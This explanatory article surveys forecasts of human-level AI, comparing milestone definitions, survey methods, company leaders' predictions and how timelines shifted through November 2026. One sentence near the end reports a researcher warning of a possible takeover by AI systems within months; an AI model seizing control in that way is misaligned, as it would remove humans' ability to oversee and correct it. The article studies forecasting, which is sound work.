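# Forecasts of human-level AGI within a few years, and how to check them against what happens

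## What does a forecast of human-level AGI say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Earlier AI systems mostly did one kind of work, such as playing chess or recognising speech, whereas an AGI could move between kinds of work as a person does. Several companies say they aim to build it. Predictions of its arrival are nearly as old as the field. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

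In the mid-2020s, some predicted dates for AGI moved to within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 under one definition and by 2116 under another.

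In AI forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level. Two timelines can give different years without conflicting. They may concern different events, or one forecaster may be giving the most likely year and the other the date by which there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level.

### What is supposed to arrive

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has largely stopped using the word AGI in its forecasts because people define it so differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead sets out a sequence of narrower milestones, each with a test.

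The lowest milestone that matters here is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading AI company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In the thought experiment that tests for it, a present-day AI company loses its human coders and gets the AI, which can use 5 percent of the company's computing power. The AI is an AC if the company's work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was much more demanding, so a forecast date for one can't be used as a date for the other. With the same 5 percent, the company had to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

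A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have what AI researchers call research taste, the judgment of which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that the company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone still covers work in only one industry.

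Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its model, the AI Futures Project made this a test about jobs, which an AI passes if it could fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

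High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the target in the large surveys of AI researchers, is broader still. It requires unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Taken literally, this includes physical work such as wiring a house, so an AI that could only do computer work would not qualify, however skilled it was.

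| Target | What the AI must be able to do | Physical work | Limit on cost | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | All coding at a leading AI company | No | 5% of the company's computing power | Not required |
| SAR | All research at such a company, coding included | No | 1% for research, 5% for coding | Not required |
| AGI | Most or all cognitive tasks, at human level or above | Usually no | Usually unstated | Usually not required |
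| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at or above top experts' level | No | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of remote jobs | Not required |
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Yes, as worded | Cheaper than human workers | Not required |

The order is only approximate. An SAR might be poor at law or medicine, and an AGI that matched ordinary people at most desk work might be much worse at AI research than the best researchers. TED-AI sets a higher standard than HLMI because it is compared with top experts, but HLMI covers a wider range of work. AGI is the loosest term in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or better, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters count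 AGI as reached only when TED-AI is reached.

The same label can also have different meanings. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used "HLMI" to mean machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This requires much less than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

None of the five requires that anyone use the AI. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that public debate tends to conflate: a system with the capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages may be long. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs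 before 2045 could both be right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people's timelines refer to, from the development of an AI system with particular capabilities to the death of every human being.

The two dates in the survey by Grace and colleagues show most clearly how much the wording matters. Respondents' answers gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should fall close together, yet the answers were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that respondents had to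 consider particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering about all labour, and that some may have thought of physical work only because the question mentioned occupations.

Small changes in definition matter proportionally even more when the forecast dates are only a few years away. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three points at which one might say that AI has automated AI research. At "adequacy", AI can make at least some progress with no humans involved. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. The author expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The same person could therefore answer "two years" or "five years" when asked how soon AI will automate AI research,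 depending on the definition.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast gives a single year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has predicted 2029 since 1999. A year alone is hard to interpret because it may be a best guess, a deadline or the middle of a wide range.

Forecasters who give a window, such as "three to five years", express some uncertainty, but they rarely state the probability that human-level AGI will arrive within it. If they repeat the same window every year, its end date moves back a year each time. To check such a forecast, a reader has to convert it into calendar dates, counting from the day it was made.

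A probability by a date is more informative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has long given a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. A single probability still leaves most of the forecast unspecified. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance by 2028 could be nearly certain of human-level AI by 2030, or could see a one-in-three chance that it won't arrive until the next century.

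A full distribution gives a probability for every date, but forecasters often summarise theirs with three points. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10 percent chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. His 50 percent date is five years after his 10 percent date, and his 90 percent date is more than fifty years after that.

Surveys build distributions in much the same way. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. Respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years out, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years out. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so Grace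 and colleagues gave the two equal weight.

A forecast in any of these forms may also be conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A conditional forecast can differ a good deal from a forecast of what will actually happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown, and that the chance of an SAR by some date is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one. The overall probability of an SAR by that date is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5 percent, which is slightly less likely than not.

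If the condition fails, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. That is reasonable, but unless a rule set beforehand defines a substantial slowdown, a forecaster whose date has passed can easily claim that one occurred.

### The most likely year and the middle of the distribution

The median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The modal date is the single most likely one. For a symmetrical distribution they coincide, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, and it can arrive very late or never. An invented forecast from early 2025 shows the effect:

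| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 18% | 31% |
| 2028 | 13% | 44% |
| 2029 | 9% | 53% |
| 2030 | 7% | 60% |
| 2031 | 6% | 66% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | – |

The most likely year is 2027, but this forecaster gives a 69 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. Averages are later still, because a few very late answers pull them up. In one group that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median answer for when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing was 2048, and the mean was 2092. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000.

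AI 2027 is the best-known case of the confusion. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still saw 2027 as the most likely year, or close to it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for AGI at publication in April 2025 as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

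When the group published later dates that winter, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared its old modal year, 2027, with new medians or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer because it compares a mode with a median. The newspapers were not solely to blame, since the group conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and people can easily read the year in a scenario's title as the prediction.

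### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that someone can check later needs an event, a calendar date, a probability and a judge. The event must be specific enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had happened. Without a probability, readers can't tell whether a miss counts against the forecaster, since events with a 30 percent chance fail to happen most of the time.

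The part of a forecast that people forget most often is who will judge the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the AI experts on its standing panel gave a 23 percent probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. An expert who was sure that progress would be slower, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, could have given the same answer. The institute later corrected the wording.

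Some important speakers make vague forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, able to work alone for days or weeks. The web page summarised a submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests better than even odds, while "could emerge as soon as" is compatible with one chance in five, and the submission's window covers all of 2027 rather than only the early part. Elsewhere in the submission, the company stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which runs until January 2029.

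Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, tried to pin the statement down in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. For the event he took the clearest consequence of the company's description: AI that can carry AI research forward without human help, at least as fast as human labour would. He would count the forecast as false if AI systems obviously could not do this, or the other remote work that the description implies, by the start of July 2027. For the probability he assumed about 50 percent, since Anthropic had given none. Rewritten on those lines, the statement becomes:

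> There is a 50 percent chance that by 1 July 2027 at least one AI company will have AI that can advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as human researchers and engineers would. Technical staff at the leading AI companies will judge whether this has happened.

Greenblatt put his own probability at around 6 percent, so the outcome will favor one view over the other, though if the event doesn't happen, that alone would be weak evidence against a 50 percent forecast. The test's weakness is still that it depends on who judges it. Employees of the companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has taken over their research, but outsiders may have to wait if a company keeps its strongest system private.

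## Who has forecast AGI within a few years, and who expects it later?

By December 2026, public forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 2027 to the next century. Heads of AI companies and a few independent forecasters gave most of the early dates, and large groups of experts gave most of the late ones. Many regular forecasters had moved their dates more than once, usually in the same direction as other forecasters at the time.

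The table lists forecasts in the order people made them. A span such as "two to three years" starts on the date of the forecast.

| Stated | Forecaster | Event | Date given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly 2025–2026 |
| Oct 2023 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 |
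| Oct 2023 | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | AI able to build a Dyson sphere (solar collectors enclosing a star) | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Oct 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Oct 2023 | The same survey | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Apr 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 "strikingly plausible" |
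| Sept 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", so about 2030–2032 |
| Oct 2024 | Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Human-level AI | Up to about 2034, perhaps much later |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | AGI | Before January 2029 |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to January 2028 |
| Feb 2025 | Metaculus | First "general AI system" | Median April 2030 |
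| Mar 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Apr 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo; Eli Lifland | TED-AI | Medians 2028; 2031 |
| Aug 2025 | François Chollet, AI researcher | AGI | About 2030 |
| Oct 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | AGI | About 2035 |
| Oct 2025 | Metaculus | First "general AI system" | Median 2033 |
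| Winter 2025–26 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median end of 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Possibly 2027–2028 |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, in the view of most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
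| Second half of 2026 | Metaculus | First "general AI system" | Median November 2030 |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Nov 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

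Few of the forecasts in this table can be compared directly. Passing for a well-educated person in conversation requires far less of an AI than doing every task more cheaply than a human worker. The dates also differ, since some are medians while others are the earliest the speaker thought possible.

### Company leaders

Hassabis has long been among the more cautious company leaders. In March 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years.

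Part of that change comes from the four months that passed between June and October. The near end of the window fell by one year and the far end by two. In calendar terms, the near end moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty, so Hassabis mostly dropped the later dates in his range. News outlets disagree about what he said before June. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that some quote longer windows from the Davos meeting and from a February summit in India. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, lists his forecast as a probability, about 50 percent by 2030.

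Amodei has forecast short timelines since 2023, but the event he forecasts has changed. In 2023 he gave two or three years for a model that would come across as a generally well-educated person. By October 2024 he was writing that Nobel-level "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. In January 2025, as Kanchwala recounts, he said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. A year later he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but could also take considerably longer. The earliest date he thinks possible for powerful AI has therefore slipped by about a year since 2024. Measuring from his 2023 forecast makes the slip look larger, because the event he described then was much easier to reach.

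Altman's dates are hard to compare because each is for a different milestone. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In January 2025 he said AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term then beginning, which ends in January 2029. That October he said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. This last date is OpenAI's target for its own product, and a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting.

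Musk has kept predicting AGI within a year or two. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, counts that forecast as missed. By January 2026 his forecast had moved to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Legg, by contrast, has given even odds of AGI by 2028 for more than a decade. For years most of his colleagues thought that date absurdly early, but several people now expect AGI sooner than he does.

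### Independent forecasters

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* did a lot to popularize 2027 as a date for AGI. He wrote in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". This claim is weaker than people often assume, since an event with a 20 or 30 percent chance can be strikingly plausible. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* compares him with Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very strong record on other questions, who gave AGI about a 28 percent chance by 2030.

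The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe, but in *The Problem* (2024) it gives a wide range rather than a date for when such AI might arrive. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

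Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, has the longest continuous record of AGI forecasts. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posed its best-known question on the subject. To count, a system must pass as human under long questioning by judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and must assemble a model car from the instructions. The second requirement involves robotics, which most company leaders leave out when they talk about AGI. Anthony (2020) posed a companion question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests that don't require a robot.

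| When | Median for a general AI system | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

The median Metaculus forecast for a fully general system moved three years later during 2025 and had moved most of the way back by the second half of 2026. The middle half of the forecast narrowed from more than sixteen years in late 2025 to less than nine a year later, so users had also become more confident. Over the same period, the median for a weakly general system hardly moved, from August to September 2027. The expected gap between the two systems shrank from about six years to about three.

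### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It also polls superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, most of which concerned politics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. Members also disagreed widely. Across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

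The panel gave its AGI dates between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a demanding event. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same article has a different version, in which the AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

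The widely quoted date of 2050 assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Panel members first estimated the probability of this, and the median was 80 percent. They then gave a year, assuming this happens, and the medians were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

Multiplying the two gives an overall forecast. If the medians are treated as if they came from one person, the chance of AGI is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The calculation is rough, because medians from different people don't combine exactly, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates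 what the panel said.

Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047. Both dates include the time the AI would need to persuade most of the panel, which could be long if the members disagree about definitions.

### Surveys of AI researchers, and the 69-year gap

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey of 2,778 researchers, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 50 percent date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

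A 13-year change in one year is large. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, but the group surveyed also changed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2022 round covered authors from two publication venues and the 2023 round covered authors from six, and that responses rose from 738 to 2,778. About 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, but those who did expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

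None of this explains why the same survey produced both 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts assigned respondents to questions at random, so the two groups should have been equally optimistic, and the definitions in the two questions are nearly equivalent.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the two versions led respondents to the question differently. Those who got the HLMI version read a definition and gave their dates. Those who got the other version first gave dates for particular occupations, then had to think of one that would be among the last to become automatable, and only then gave a date for all occupations. They had just been thinking about the hardest case, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the last one.

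Someone who reads "every task" without any examples can easily imagine a typical task instead, which is a bigger mistake than it seems. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten especially difficult occupations a 90 percent chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten were independent, the chance that all of them would be automatable by then is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A researcher might notice this when considering the occupations one by one, but might simply answer 90 percent when imagining "AI that can do everything" as a single invention. The occupations aren't independent, since one advance could automate several, so the chance for all ten would be between 35 and 90 percent.

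This explanation is plausible, and although nobody has tested it properly, a later result fits it. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. (Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.) HLMI would have to be able to do mathematics too, yet researchers in the 2023 survey had put HLMI seven years earlier than that. Again, researchers gave a later date when asked about one concrete, difficult piece of work than when asked about all work.

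Newspapers and company presentations mostly quote 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, argues for combining the answers to both questions into one forecast and always showing how widely individual answers vary. Its author is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and one could object that averaging two confused answers doesn't remove the confusion. But quoting 2047 alone discards the answers of people who, by chance, got the other wording.

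### Researchers who doubt the current approach

Several well-known researchers think that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to AGI without major new ideas. Even so, most of the dates they give for AGI are before 2047.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. He said this was consistent with Altman's forecast of a few thousand days, but that it could take much longer, as such things usually do. Chollet, who designed a well-known set of visual puzzles to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems, said in August 2025 that he had shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, has for years put the chance of human-level AI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. Karpathy, a co-founder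 of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

These researchers disagree with the companies more about which method will produce AGI than about which decade it will arrive in. If they are right about the method, their dates depend on an invention that nobody has made yet, so they should be less certain of those dates than someone who extrapolates from existing systems. Sutton and LeCun both give wide ranges, which reflect this uncertainty.

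Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most persistent public critic of language models, has mostly said when AGI will not arrive. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. That forecast is easier to check than most others in this debate, but he could have made it whether he expected AGI in 2030 or 2080.

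People who follow AI closely and still have very long timelines tend to doubt that AI's test scores are a good guide to whether it can do whole jobs. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031. The two disagree partly about how much can be inferred from test scores.

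### How the dates moved

Forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier from 2023 to early 2025, later during the rest of 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The clearest record of these shifts is *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which charts when fifteen forecasters expected AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The fifteen include Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch, the forecasting company that published the chart.

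Most of the fifteen forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The chart is a rough guide, since its author chose the forecasters, rounded their statements to four points in time and admits that for some of them the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch".

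When fifteen people revise their forecasts in the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they follow the same model releases and read one another's posts. If ten of them shorten their timelines in the same spring, they may be reacting to one piece of news rather than making ten separate judgments. FutureSearch also points out that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next month already has a reason to adopt it now. The chart's author nevertheless felt fairly sure which way the next update would go.

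The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed revisions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. They had seen faster progress in coding than they expected, but Kokotajlo also now thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person one year, rather than three. A forecast date can therefore move a long way even when AI progresses exactly as expected, if the forecaster changes their mind about how much progress the milestone requires.

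Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier by August. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50 percent.

Large panels seem to have moved much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The question was about AI's impact rather than when AGI would arrive, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how their timelines changed.

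### The November 2026 shift

In November 2026 several forecasters shortened their timelines within days of one another. The main cause was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months before, had put the chance of AI producing a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought an SAR would likely arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent, so some of them still thought it less likely than not. They also said that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the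 main conclusions.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, collected other people's reactions. Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause in development. In 2023 he had given only a 15 percent chance that AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. The two statements aren't directly comparable, because one is a probability and the other a warning about what could happen, but his view had clearly changed a great deal. Patel, who interviewed Christiano both times, now expected superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025 Patel had argued that AGI was not around the corner, and had given even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

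Mowshowitz thought these changes were in the right direction but worried that some people had gone too far and were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He thought an SAR in 2027 was slightly less likely than not, and he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 even without a deliberate slowdown. So his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is fairly small, and an SAR in early 2028 would be compatible with both forecasts.

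He also complained that the news wasn't very new. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he thought forecasters should have taken more notice then. If so, part of the November shift was a delayed reaction, and the evidence changed less that month than the sudden change in dates suggests. METR's estimate was also uncertain, since its staff would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz pointed out that when progress is accelerating, small differences in the rate of acceleration make large differences to the date.

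The LEAP panel had answered six months earlier, so its median of 2050 can't show whether a broader group of experts would have reacted to METR's report the same way.

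## Why do some forecasters expect it within a few years?

Forecasters with short timelines mostly extrapolate trends. Companies have rapidly increased the resources they put into AI, and their systems have been completing longer and longer tasks. If both trends continue, AI will be able to do much of AI research before 2030 and could then speed up its own development. The trends alone might lead someone to expect AGI around 2030, but forecasts of AGI in 2027 also depend on the speed-up.

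### The drivers of progress

Developers have improved their systems in four main ways. The oldest is to enlarge pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a neural network predicts missing pieces of text and the training software adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after each attempt. The computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year since the early 2010s. Researchers have also made training more efficient, so the computation needed for the same performance falls to about a tenth every two years. This is equivalent to about a threefold increase in computation each year. Multiplying the two rates gives about twelvefold annual growth in what forecasters call effective compute.

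At that rate, effective compute grows 300,000-fold in about five years. It grew by roughly that much between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams in 2023. If the trend holds, effective compute will have grown by the same factor again by around 2028. This suggests how much could change by then, but it doesn't show that the result would be AGI, because nobody has a formula for converting effective compute into the ability to do particular jobs.

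Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to favor the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then train the next model on the correct solutions, and that model can solve harder problems and produce better training material. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the subject can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, scored about 70 percent a year later.

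Reasoning models can also make good use of extra computation while answering. A chatbot from early 2024 could think usefully for about a minute before its mistakes accumulated, and the first reasoning models could think for the equivalent of about an hour. Finally, developers run models in agent software, which gives the models tools and lets them work through many steps without a person prompting each one.

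The argument that these improvements will continue until at least 2028 rests largely on funding. Amodei has estimated that a training run at the end of the second 300,000-fold increase would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can pay out of their profits. AI revenue also grows every year. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and that revenue from its coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after release.

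Spending can't grow like this for long. The best chips improve by about 35 percent a year, so spending on the largest training runs has to roughly triple each year for their computation to quadruple. If a run cost $10 billion in 2028, its successors would cost about $90 billion in 2030 and $800 billion in 2032. The supply of researchers is limited too. Many people who make this argument therefore expect either AGI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown, which helps explain why forecasts such as Lifland's peak in the next few years but have a very long tail.

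The slowdown could also come earlier, because the gains from reinforcement learning may have been partly a one-off. Developers spent very little on it at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, probably spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, so larger companies could spend a thousand times as much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computation, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though it still said the current rate suggested a median of about three years to AGI. METR's measurements showed no such slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

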